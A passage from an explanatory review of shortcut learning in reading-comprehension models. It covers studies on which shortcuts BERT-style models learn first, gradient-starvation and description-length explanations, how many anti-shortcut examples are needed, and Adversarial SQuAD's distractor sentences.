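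They also limited the information BERT could use for its final prediction by masking some of the 768 numbers, called hidden units, that represent each token in its last layer. BERT reached 91 F1 on the shortcut versions with 96 units unmasked but needed 384 to do so on the challenging ones. One question asks where the president of Brazil lives. With 48 units, BERT answered with the Palácio da Alvorada when it was the only place in the passage. When the passage also mentioned the Monumental Axis, BERT answered with that instead until it could use the whole layer.

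The paper describes this as a test of how many parameters each kind of question requires. But the earlier layers kept working in full, so the test doesn't show whether a much smaller model could learn the shortcut.

SpM-Para gave similar results on both tests. The shortcut versions are clearly easier for BERT to learn, but the need to recognize paraphrases may not be the only reason:

- In QWM-Para, the shortcut passages are often shorter, so there are fewer places to look.
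- In SpM-Para, the shortcut passages contain the answer twice, and the training loss accepts either place, so a random guess is more likely to be right.
- Some machine paraphrases are wrong, as in 4 of the 40 challenging questions that the researchers checked, and a model can fit those only by memorizing them or guessing.

Human paraphrases would remove only the last of these problems.

### The order of learning

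To see when models learn each kind of question, Lai and colleagues tracked test scores during training on mixtures with 10% and 90% shortcut questions. Scores on the shortcut versions rose much faster at first in all eight experiments. After this early rise, the gap between the two versions either narrowed slightly or stayed about the same:

| Model and dataset | 10% shortcut questions | 90% shortcut questions |
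|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, QWM-Para | narrowed | stayed |
| BiDAF, SpM-Para | narrowed | stayed |
| BERT, QWM-Para | narrowed | narrowed |
| BERT, SpM-Para | stayed | stayed |

With 10% shortcut questions from QWM-Para, the gap between BiDAF's scores on shortcut and challenging questions peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24, while its score on challenging questions rose above 60. With 90%, its score on shortcut questions stayed around 85 and its score on challenging ones hardly moved for the next 800 steps. The mixture therefore seems to affect BiDAF's later progress. Whether BERT's gap narrowed depended on the dataset, not the mixture, although the gap stayed larger with 90% shortcut questions.

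The delay also shows up in individual questions. BERT, trained on SpM-Para with 10% shortcut questions, could answer "Why do these defections occur?" by step 380 if the passage used the same words as the question, but took until step 630 if the passage only said what the errors "are caused by".

Models improved faster on shortcut questions even when nine in ten training questions were challenging, so this early lead doesn't depend on shortcut questions being common. In QWM-Para, looking for an entity of the right type also improves a model's guesses on challenging questions. Training on those questions can therefore teach type matching too, and a model that has learned only type matching will do better on the shortcut versions.

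### What the remaining questions can teach

Lai and colleagues suggest that the cause is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Early in training, learning the shortcut is the easiest way to reduce the loss. The model then answers most training questions correctly, and it may not learn anything more sophisticated from the few it still gets wrong. The researchers present this as a guess. They recorded scores during training but did not measure gradients.

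If a model gives the right answer probability *p*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's score has size 1 − *p*. A question therefore influences training less as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

Suppose a shortcut solves 90 of 100 training questions, and the model initially gives each right answer a probability of 0.10. After learning the shortcut, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on those 90 questions and 0.05 on the other 10, where the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

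| Questions | Weight of each before | Total before | Weight of each after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 shortcut questions | 0.90 | 81 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 10 anti-shortcut questions | 0.90 | 9 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| All 100 | | 90 | | 10.4 |

A model could answer all 100 questions by comprehension, so at first all of them can help teach it, with a total weight of 90. After the model learns the shortcut, the total falls to 10.4. The 10 anti-shortcut questions have lost no weight and now make up 91% of the total. The drop comes from the 90 shortcut questions, which could also have taught comprehension but now contribute almost nothing. If the mixture were reversed, with 10 shortcut questions and 90 anti-shortcut ones, a total weight of 85.6 would remain.

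A smaller total gradient doesn't necessarily slow learning. Lai and colleagues trained their models with Adam and a variant of it, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all the gradients shrink together, the steps stay about the same size, and the 10 remaining questions could determine most of their direction.

A model might also learn little from the challenging questions because many training steps would include none. At six questions per step and a 90% share of shortcut questions, about 53% of BERT's steps would have no challenging question (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Lai and colleagues also suggest that a model may not easily improve on the few challenging questions without getting worse on the many shortcut ones.

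Evidence from image classification suggests that a few exceptions to a shortcut can sometimes have a large effect. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examines networks trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color usually indicates the label. At a high learning rate, meaning large training steps, a single large update sometimes reset a network's growing use of color. The researchers presume that misclassified digits with the unusual color caused these updates.

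### Simple functions first

Lai and colleagues link their results to the more general idea that neural networks learn simple functions before complex ones. They write that earlier work proved this and that their experiments confirm it for reading comprehension. The work they cite, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), is mainly experimental and uses images and artificial data.

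Nakkiran and colleagues measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If *F* is the network's prediction, *L* the linear classifier's prediction and *Y* the correct label, their measure is

μ = I(*F*; *Y*) − I(*F*; *Y* | *L*).

The first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives when we know the linear classifier's prediction. If the second term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

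In the first phase of training, a linear classifier explained most of the network's success on several tasks. In one task, the network had to distinguish five classes of small photographs from five others. When it had become as accurate as the linear classifier, the classifier explained 80% of its success, while a random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The network later became more accurate but kept what it had learned at first.

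Nakkiran and colleagues prove only one theorem, which is about keeping a simple solution, not finding one. It applies to a linear classifier trained with squared error on artificial data with one useful feature and much noise. If training starts close enough to the simple solution, the classifier can fit every noisy training example and still do well on new ones. The researchers leave open why networks learn a linear function first.

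Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, prove that early in training, the outputs of a two-layer network with inputs of *d* numbers each stay close to those of a nearly linear model trained on the same data. This lasts for a number of steps proportional to *d* log *d* divided by the learning rate, and the average squared difference between the outputs shrinks as *d* grows. In one of their experiments, with *d* = 50, the losses of the two models were indistinguishable for 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve.

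The proof assumes squared error, random starting parameters, a large enough network and training set, and inputs that meet certain statistical conditions. Hu and colleagues also offer partial theory and some image experiments for deeper networks. None of this matches fine-tuning BERT, which starts from pre-trained parameters and uses cross-entropy.

A shortcut is also not the same as a linear function. Matching words requires comparing the question with the passage, whereas a linear function of the two only adds a separate contribution from each. These results therefore make it plausible that models learn shortcuts first, but don't predict it. What counts as simple for BERT probably depends on what it learned in pre-training.

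### Gradient starvation

Separate theoretical work examines what happens after a network has learned one useful feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strength in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). When a network can already classify an example with a strong feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning anything else. Lai and colleagues suggest the same mechanism.

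For their proof, they take two features with strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, where the first is stronger. Let *z*₂ be how strongly the fully trained network responds to the weaker one. Then

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the strong feature makes the network rely less on the weak one, even though the weak one is as informative as before. The theorem requires that the two features occur together in some examples. Such examples resemble questions that a model can answer either by a shortcut or by comprehension.

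The theorem covers two-class classification with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large parameters. It assumes a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its parameters during training. A "feature" here is a direction computed from how the network's outputs depend on its parameters, and it may not correspond to a recognizable property such as answer type.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained an ordinary deep network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. The network classified 94.6% of all test photographs correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. They then added a penalty on large outputs, which in their theory keeps one feature from blocking the learning of another. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, and overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. This result is better evidence for the mechanism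 than the order of learning alone, although the penalty had four settings to tune and might help for some other reason.

Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn chess or just learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. The researchers say that learning the arrows is not harmful in itself, and that gradient starvation can even help when new data contain the same strong feature, because the network ignores weaker features that might be noise.

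Two theoretical papers from 2026 give conditions under which a shortcut gets ahead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) again assumes a nearly linear network, and finds that it learns the shortcut feature faster at first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut feature and the intended one, and α reflects how often the shortcut feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.9, the shortcut feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended one to be learned first. At α = 0.5 or below, it can't be learned first. Lai and colleagues found that models did better on shortcut questions early in training even when these made up only 10% of the training set. This doesn't conflict with the condition, because a shortcut that fails to identify the answer in their data doesn't necessarily favor a wrong one. Type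 matching, for example, still narrows the choice to a few candidates.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) does not assume near-linearity. In its task, the label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. This is closer to matching a question with a passage than a linear task is. The paper proves that a shortcut whose correlation with the label is as strong as possible can keep a two-layer network from learning the combination, even when there is just enough data to learn it without the shortcut.

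### Other explanations

A network may also keep relying on a shortcut when it still has enough gradient to learn from. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies artificial tasks in which a stable feature predicts every label perfectly and a shortcut predicts most of them. The trained models still depended more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, even after they had fit every training example and their loss was around one billionth. They used the shortcut where it worked and overfit the remaining examples, fitting them in a way that fails on new data.

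The paper attributes this to a bias in cross-entropy training. Gradient descent tends toward the classifier with the largest margin, the one that keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes. A strong shortcut can provide a larger margin than the stable feature, so the model relies on the shortcut even though the stable feature predicts every label correctly.

A model may score low on challenging test questions because it failed to learn from the challenging questions in its training set or because it memorized them. We could tell these explanations apart by testing the model on those training questions. If a model trained on 90% shortcut questions still gets them wrong, it has failed to learn from them. If it gets them right but fails on similar new ones, it has probably memorized them. Lai and colleagues report only test scores for their mixtures, so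 their results fit both explanations.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference for shortcuts by the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and then the correct answers given that rule. A shortcut takes few bits to describe, but each question it gets wrong adds bits to the description of the answers. If, to use invented numbers, comprehension takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut and saves 5 bits on every question where the shortcut fails, comprehension has the smaller total after more than 400 such questions. When the shortcut fails on a tenth of the data, that requires more than 4,000 training questions.

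According to Marty and colleagues' theory, a larger dataset can make a model switch from the shortcut to the intended solution, even if the mix of examples stays the same. They tested the theory on partly artificial data, and the networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order.

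## Which shortcut is learned first, and how many anti-shortcut examples prevent it

The experiments described so far mostly dealt with one shortcut at a time, but a single question often allows several. Shinoda and colleagues use "learnability" to mean how easily a model picks up a given shortcut. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, they compared the learnability of five shortcuts, three in extractive datasets and two in multiple-choice ones, and asked whether learnability predicts how many anti-shortcut examples a training set needs. They published a shorter Japanese version, *質問応答モデルはどのショートカットを優先して学習するか？*, in 2024.

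### Training where every shortcut works

A model might prefer one shortcut simply because it works on more of the training questions. To rule this out, Shinoda and colleagues trained models only on questions where all the shortcuts work. For SQuAD and Natural Questions, they fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on questions that the position, word and type rules all solve, then tested the models on questions that only one of the three rules solves.

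The earlier question "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" can be paired with the passage "Marta Lindqvist drew up the plans for the Harrow Bridge in 1911. Owen Pryce designed the Harrow Bridge lamps." Only the position rule reliably gives the right answer here. A model that has learned to look in the first sentence will answer "Marta Lindqvist". One that has learned to look in the sentence most similar to the question will answer "Owen Pryce", and one that only looks for a person could choose either.

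In both datasets, among questions that only one rule solved, the models scored highest on those that the position rule solved, and this held throughout training. They scored even higher when a second rule worked too, so they had learned a combination of shortcuts.

Differences in question difficulty probably don't explain why the models learned the position rule first, although each of the three rules was tested on different questions. Questions where only the word rule works should be easier for any reader, because they resemble the sentence containing the answer. The models still did better on questions where only the position rule works, even though another sentence resembles those questions more.

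The training questions are a subset of the first-sentence questions that Ko and colleagues used, so the models unsurprisingly learned to look in the first sentence. The new finding is that the models relied on this rule more than on two others that worked equally well in training.

### A telltale word in the options

For RACE and ReClor, Shinoda and colleagues compared two other shortcuts. The first is lexical overlap, which means choosing the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage or the question. If six of an option's eight words occur there, its overlap is 0.75. The second is choosing an option because it contains a particular word that tends to appear in correct options. This shortcut counts as working if the correct option contains that word.

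They chose the word with a test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Suppose that *n* options in the training set contain the word *w*, and that a share $\hat{p}$ of them are correct. The test compares this share with the chance rate $p_0$, which is 1/4 for four options:

$z = \dfrac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$

The denominator is the amount by which $\hat{p}$ would typically differ from $p_0$ if the word had nothing to do with the answer. For a word that occurs in 400 options, it is 0.022. If 150 of those options are correct, $\hat{p}$ is 0.375 and *z* is 5.8, far too high for a coincidence. If 100 are correct, $\hat{p}$ equals $p_0$ and *z* is 0.

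The formula in the Japanese version leaves out the subtraction of $p_0$. *CKBP v2* (2023), which applies the same test to a collection of commonsense statements, includes the subtraction, as Gardner and colleagues do. Without it, a word that is correct exactly as often as chance would score 0.58√*n*, so common words would score high even if they didn't help predict the answer.

The reported scores suggest that this is only a misprint and that Shinoda and colleagues did subtract the chance rate in their calculations. The highest score in RACE is 23.6, for the word "and". Without the subtraction, any word found in more than about 1,700 options would score higher than that, even if those options were correct only at the chance rate. "The" must occur in far more than 1,700 of RACE's nearly 400,000 options, but it isn't among the seven highest-scoring words.

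After "and", the highest-scoring words in RACE were "above", "may", "b" and "c". Most of these probably come from options such as "both B and C" or "all of the above", which exam writers seem to make correct more often than not. In ReClor, the highest-scoring word was "a", with a much lower score of 6.7.

A high score means the correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the correlation may still be weak. If "a" occurred in 4,000 of ReClor's options, a score of 6.7 would mean that 29.6% of them were correct instead of 25%. A rare word can get a high score from few options. "Stays" scored 4.2 in ReClor, the score a word would get if it occurred in only six options, all of them correct. Gardner and colleagues note that the test relies on an approximation that needs a large *n*. *CKBP v2* ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times.

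Gardner and colleagues propose the test because they think that no single word should reveal the answer in a task meant to measure language understanding. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negative review, and decides from the whole sentence. They also explain how such correlations arise. Suppose that positive and negative labels are equally common, and that people who collect examples reject a negative one containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draw another. The share of examples with "amazing" that are positive then becomes

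$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \dfrac{1}{2 - r}$.

With *r* = 0.5, the share is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes these correlations easier to detect because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, from about 3 with 100 examples to 33 with 10,000.

Models respond to such words. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT (a relative of BERT) that had been trained on SNLI. High-*z* words raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-*z* words. For RoBERTa trained on a different inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

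In the experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, the correct option in every training question contained the telltale word and had the greatest overlap. Early in training, BERT and RoBERTa did better on test questions where only overlap identified the correct option. By the end of training, they did better on questions where only the telltale word identified it, on both RACE and ReClor.

The researchers suggest that a model needs a few hundred training steps to learn that one particular word goes with correct answers. Comparing words across the input may be easier for BERT and RoBERTa, because every layer relates each word to all the others. If so, the shortcut a model learns first need not be the one it relies on most after training. The earlier finding that models learn shortcut questions before challenging ones doesn't show which of several shortcuts will dominate by the end of training.

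This experiment also doesn't show how much models use the word "a" after training on all of ReClor. The correct option always contained "a" in the selected training questions, but the correlation may be too weak in the full dataset for models to learn it.

### Flatter and deeper minima

To find out why models learn some shortcuts rather than others, Shinoda and colleagues trained a separate BERT model for each shortcut, using questions where only that shortcut works. They assumed that each model learned its shortcut. Each model did best on test questions of the same kind it was trained on, which supports the assumption. They then measured each model's loss on the questions where all the shortcuts work, before and after slightly changing its parameters.

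If θ stands for the model's parameters, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two random directions of change, the plotted surface is

$f(a, b) = L(\theta + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2)$,

where *L* is the loss. The trained model is at the center, where *a* and *b* are both 0. A surface is deep if the loss at the center is low, and flat if the loss stays nearly constant over a large area around it. The surfaces for position and for the telltale word tended to be deeper and flatter than those for the other shortcuts, which roughly matches the order of preference in the first experiment. A wide, deep valley might be easier for training to find, and other research has linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

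This is weak evidence for a cause. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and the plot varies them along only two random directions, so the loss could rise steeply along others without the plot showing it. The plot also shows only the area around the finished model, not the path to it from BERT's pre-trained parameters, and even a wide valley can be hard to reach from that starting point.

Flatness also depends on how the model's weights are scaled. BERT contains pairs of matrices applied in sequence with nothing nonlinear between them. If we multiply the first matrix by 10 and divide the second by 10, every prediction stays the same. But a change of a given size now matters much more in the second matrix and much less in the first, so the same model can look flatter or steeper. The plotting method that Shinoda and colleagues followed, from Li and colleagues (2018), reduces this problem by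 adjusting the random directions to the size of the weights. This adjustment doesn't show that flatness explains why a model prefers one shortcut, and the experiment did not change a shortcut's flatness to see whether the preference changed too.

The depth of the surface is the loss of a model that learned one shortcut, measured on questions where all the shortcuts work. A low loss means that this shortcut alone is enough to answer those questions confidently.

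### Counting bits

The third comparison uses minimum description length. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the questions and passages, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits the answers in blocks, and after each block both train the same model on all the answers sent so far. The better the model predicts the next block, the fewer bits it takes to send. An answer to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with probability 0.5 takes one bit and an answer with probability 0.25 takes two.

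Call the blocks $B_1$ to $B_S$, and let $q_j(n)$ be the probability that the model used for block $B_j$ assigns to the right answer to question *n*. The total number of bits is

$\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{S} \sum_{n \in B_j} -\log_2 q_j(n)$.

For each block, the sender and receiver train the model from scratch on all the earlier blocks. No model has been trained before the first block, so every possible answer in that block gets the same probability.

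The table shows an invented case with eight four-option questions, sent in three blocks. For each task, it gives the probability of the right answer and the cost of the whole block.

| Questions sent | Model trained on | Easy task | Bits | Hard task | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
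| Total | | | 7.3 | | 12.0 |

Sending all the answers without any model would take 16 bits. Even if a model eventually learns both tasks perfectly, the hard one takes more bits because the model makes poor predictions for longer. Researchers had already used this method to study what pre-trained models encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends it because it measures both how well a model can do a task and how much effort it takes to learn. Marty and colleagues count the bits needed to describe a rule separately from the bits needed to correct its mistakes, whereas this method includes the bits needed to learn the rule in those used to send the early answers.

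Shinoda and colleagues applied the formula to questions where only one shortcut works. They used 1,400 questions for each shortcut in SQuAD, 4,000 in Natural Questions, 3,000 in RACE and 300 in ReClor. The table gives the average over five runs in kilobits.

| Dataset | Only working shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Word | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
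| Natural Questions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Telltale word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Telltale word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The datasets have different numbers of questions, so values are comparable only within a dataset. In Natural Questions, position took roughly half as many bits as either of the other two shortcuts with BERT, and about 60% as many with RoBERTa. The SQuAD results are mixed. With BERT, position took slightly fewer bits than word matching, but the difference was 0.29 kilobits and the standard deviations across runs were 0.12 and 0.24. With RoBERTa, word matching took fewer, at 3.73 kilobits against 4.22 for position. Shinoda and colleagues connect this exception with the first experiment, in which RoBERTa also learned word matching readily on SQuAD.

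For the multiple-choice datasets, guessing takes two bits per question, or 6 kilobits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed only 0.52 kilobits when the telltale word worked, or 0.17 bits per question, so it must have given most of the right answers a high probability early on. The shortcut counts as working whenever the correct option contains "and", even if a wrong option contains it too and the word therefore doesn't identify the answer. BERT could hardly have reached 0.17 bits per question if that were common, unless it also used some other cue.

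In ReClor, guessing would take 0.6 kilobits. The overlap shortcut reduced this only to 0.55 for BERT and 0.52 for RoBERTa, so the models had barely begun to learn it from 300 questions. The telltale word "a" reduced it to 0.33 for BERT, or 1.1 bits per question. That is about what it takes to choose between two options, perhaps because "a" is so common that a wrong option often contains it too.

RoBERTa needed fewer bits than BERT in every row. It also did better on anti-shortcut examples in the first experiment, so Shinoda and colleagues conclude that description length partly reflects how good a model is in general. Description length also reflects everything else that makes one group of questions easier than another, such as the small number of places where an answer in the first sentence can start. Because it measures how fast a model learns, it can confirm that some shortcuts are easier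 to learn but can't explain why.

### Changing the share of anti-shortcut examples

In their last experiment, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in training while keeping the total number of examples the same. They tested the three extractive shortcuts on SQuAD and the two multiple-choice shortcuts on RACE, comparing scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut test questions. With no anti-shortcut examples in training, these scores differed significantly for all five shortcuts. The gap disappeared when anti-shortcut examples made up 70% of the training set for position, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for overlap. Changing the share did not close the gap for word matching or type matching.

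The researchers conclude that the more learnable a shortcut is, the smaller the share of anti-shortcut examples needed to prevent it. For less learnable shortcuts, they recommend changing the loss function or the model instead. This relationship would be useful to know when building a dataset, but there are other explanations for the pattern.

In ordinary SQuAD, about 68% of training answers are outside the first sentence, so a training set with 70% anti-shortcut examples for position has almost the usual mix. Ko and colleagues had already found no position gap in BERT after ordinary training. For word matching, however, Sugawara and colleagues counted only about a quarter of ordinary SQuAD questions as anti-shortcut examples.

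How often a shortcut would succeed by chance also matters. If overlap were unrelated to the answer in RACE, the option with the greatest overlap would still be correct in 25% of questions, leaving 75% as anti-shortcut examples. When 90% of examples are anti-shortcut, that option is correct only 10% of the time, while each of the other three is correct 30% of the time on average. A model trained on this mix can score higher by avoiding the option with the greatest overlap, so the two scores may have met at 90% because the model had learned to do this, and not because it had stopped using overlap.

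For the telltale-word shortcut, an example counts as anti-shortcut if the correct option lacks "and", whether or not a wrong option contains it. But only questions with "and" in a wrong option teach a model that the word can mislead. A training set with 80% anti-shortcut examples may therefore contain a much smaller share of these counterexamples.

### What equal scores can hide

Equal scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions don't prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut. Suppose a model would score 80 on the shortcut questions and 85 on the anti-shortcut ones if it didn't use the shortcut. If the shortcut adds five points to the first score, both scores will be 85 even though the model is using it.

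The opposite error seems more likely for word matching and type matching, because their anti-shortcut questions may be harder. On Lai and colleagues' paired questions, a gap in scores remained even after training only on the challenging versions. If a model without shortcuts would score 90 on the shortcut questions and 80 on the anti-shortcut questions, training that only discourages the shortcut could not close the gap.

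This alone could produce the order that Shinoda and colleagues found on SQuAD. Questions are about equally hard for BERT after ordinary training whether the answer is in the first sentence or a later one, so the position gap can close completely. For the other two shortcuts, part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the questions and need not reflect how learnable the shortcuts are.

A general rule would also rest on few cases. The 70% figure comes from SQuAD and the 80% and 90% figures from RACE, which has a different kind of answer and a different chance rate. Within SQuAD, the experiment compares one shortcut whose gap closed with two whose gaps did not. Within RACE, it compares two shortcuts whose figures are one 10-point step apart.

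The number of anti-shortcut examples may matter more than their share of the training set. According to the theory of Marty and colleagues, comprehension becomes worthwhile after a certain number of questions on which the shortcut fails. In a training set ten times as large, a tenth of the share would supply the same number. Shinoda and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether the requirement is a certain share or a certain number.

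### Counterexamples to an easy cue

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied the same question with simpler tasks and seem to have found the opposite. They started from an error that BERT makes after training on a large inference dataset. It concludes from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because both sentences contain the same words. It does this even though the first sentence doesn't imply the second in 10% of the training examples with such overlap, and even though researchers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal vectors more than 90% of the time.

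They attribute a model's choice of feature to how easily it can extract each one and how much evidence the training data contains against the easier one. To test this, they built tasks with two features. The target feature always determines the label. The spurious feature, or cue, at first appears only when the target does. They then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set with counterexamples, in which the cue appears without the target and the label is negative.

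In the first set of tasks, a small recurrent network trained on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was whether a sequence contained the number 2. When the target was whether it contained the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough for the network to make no errors. When the target was whether the first number equaled the last, the network still failed with a large share of counterexamples. By the paper's measure, detecting the number 2 took about 0.4 kilobits and detecting the matching numbers took 398. Guessing would require only 200 kilobits, but the network overfit the small early blocks of data and made confident errors on the next ones.

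The second set used English sentences from 20 templates, and the models had to decide whether each was grammatical. One template concerns the word "ever", which needs a negation in the right place, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation but is ungrammatical, so it is a counterexample to the cue "contains a negation word". For each template, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model's F-score on the classification task exceeded 0.99.

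They compared this share with the ratio

$\dfrac{\text{description length of the cue}}{\text{description length of the target}}$.

A low ratio means that the cue is much easier to extract than the target. Models needed a larger share of counterexamples when the ratio was lower, with a rank correlation between the two of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, models sometimes learned the target without any counterexamples. For BERT, the cue's description length alone had a correlation of −0.71 with the required share.

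*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses artificial classification data and also distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models also prefer easily extracted features when they learn from rewards instead of labeled examples. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which trained RoBERTa on data where a surface rule and a linguistic rule both work, reports that pre-training can teach a model to prefer the linguistic rule, but only with a great deal of text.

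Some of the tasks needed very few counterexamples, which fits with the large gradients that such examples produce once a model has learned the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) found that in small networks trained with 90% shortcut examples, the gradient from the anti-shortcut examples was roughly 9 to 17 times as large as the gradient from the rest. But large gradients don't guarantee that a model will abandon the shortcut. One-layer networks trained with at least 70% shortcut examples kept relying on it, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions throughout training.

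### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers reach opposite conclusions. All three extractive shortcuts in SQuAD compete with the same target, comprehension, so the ratio that Lovering and colleagues use should be lowest for position, the easiest shortcut. Position should then need the most anti-shortcut examples, but Shinoda and colleagues found that it needed the fewest. The Japanese version of their paper cites Lovering and colleagues as a reason to expect a similar tendency in reading comprehension, but doesn't discuss the disagreement.

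These conclusions rest on different measurements, however. Lovering and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to learn to detect a cue, whereas Shinoda and colleagues calculate how many it takes to learn to answer questions where a shortcut works, which includes finding the right words inside the right sentence. Even if a cue is very easy to detect, a model could still have most of the question-answering task left to learn.

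The two studies also define success differently. Lovering and colleagues require almost perfect performance on a task that BERT and T5 can solve when they have only the target feature to learn. A model that still relies on a misleading cue can't meet this standard, and the difficulty of the test sentences hardly matters because these models can get nearly all of them right. Shinoda and colleagues require only equal scores on two groups of examples, so differences in difficulty between the groups affect the result directly. Their anti-shortcut examples also include questions where the telltale word doesn't appear, whereas every counterexample in Lovering and colleagues' study contains the cue.

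Both sets of results can therefore be correct. Lovering and colleagues have better evidence on whether an easier shortcut takes more anti-shortcut examples to overcome, because they made 20 controlled comparisons per model, while Shinoda and colleagues studied five shortcuts in two datasets. Lovering and colleagues concede that they have not shown extractability to be the cause, and results from artificial grammar tasks may not hold for real questions. But the results of Shinoda and colleagues are not a good reason to add fewer anti-shortcut examples when a shortcut is easy to learn.

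A fairer test for reading comprehension would give each shortcut its own baseline, which is the score a model gets on new anti-shortcut examples after training only on anti-shortcut examples. The next step would be to add shortcut examples to the training data and find the smallest number of anti-shortcut examples that keeps the score close to the baseline. Low scores caused by harder questions would then no longer be mistaken for the effect of a stronger shortcut.

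## Test sets that defeat shortcuts, and the effect of training on them

The examples in an ordinary dataset that defeat a shortcut may simply be harder than the rest, so researchers have also created such examples deliberately, by altering existing questions and passages or by paying people to write new questions. These examples can be used to test a model or added to its training set in the hope that it stops using the shortcut.

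### Adding a sentence that resembles the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the test set known as Adversarial SQuAD. One of its passages says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of several BiDAF models, which combines their predictions, answered correctly at first. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

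Their main procedure, AddSent, makes such sentences as follows. The example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. For this question it is "Central Park".
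3. Turn the two into a statement with about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Ask five crowdworkers to correct the sentence, each separately, and three others to reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the right answer.
5. Try each remaining version at the end of the passage and keep the one on which the model does worst.

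The new sentence repeats much of the question and usually contains a second candidate answer of the right type, so it can mislead models that rely on either word matching or type matching.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, sixteen published models averaged 75.4 F1 with the original passages and 36.4 with the altered ones. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. But AddSent scores use the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people who answer five versions of a question will sometimes get one wrong. Jia and Liang therefore also tested a single randomly chosen version, which they call AddOneSent. People scored 89.2 on it, a loss of 3.4 points, while the models averaged 46.6, a loss of nearly 29.

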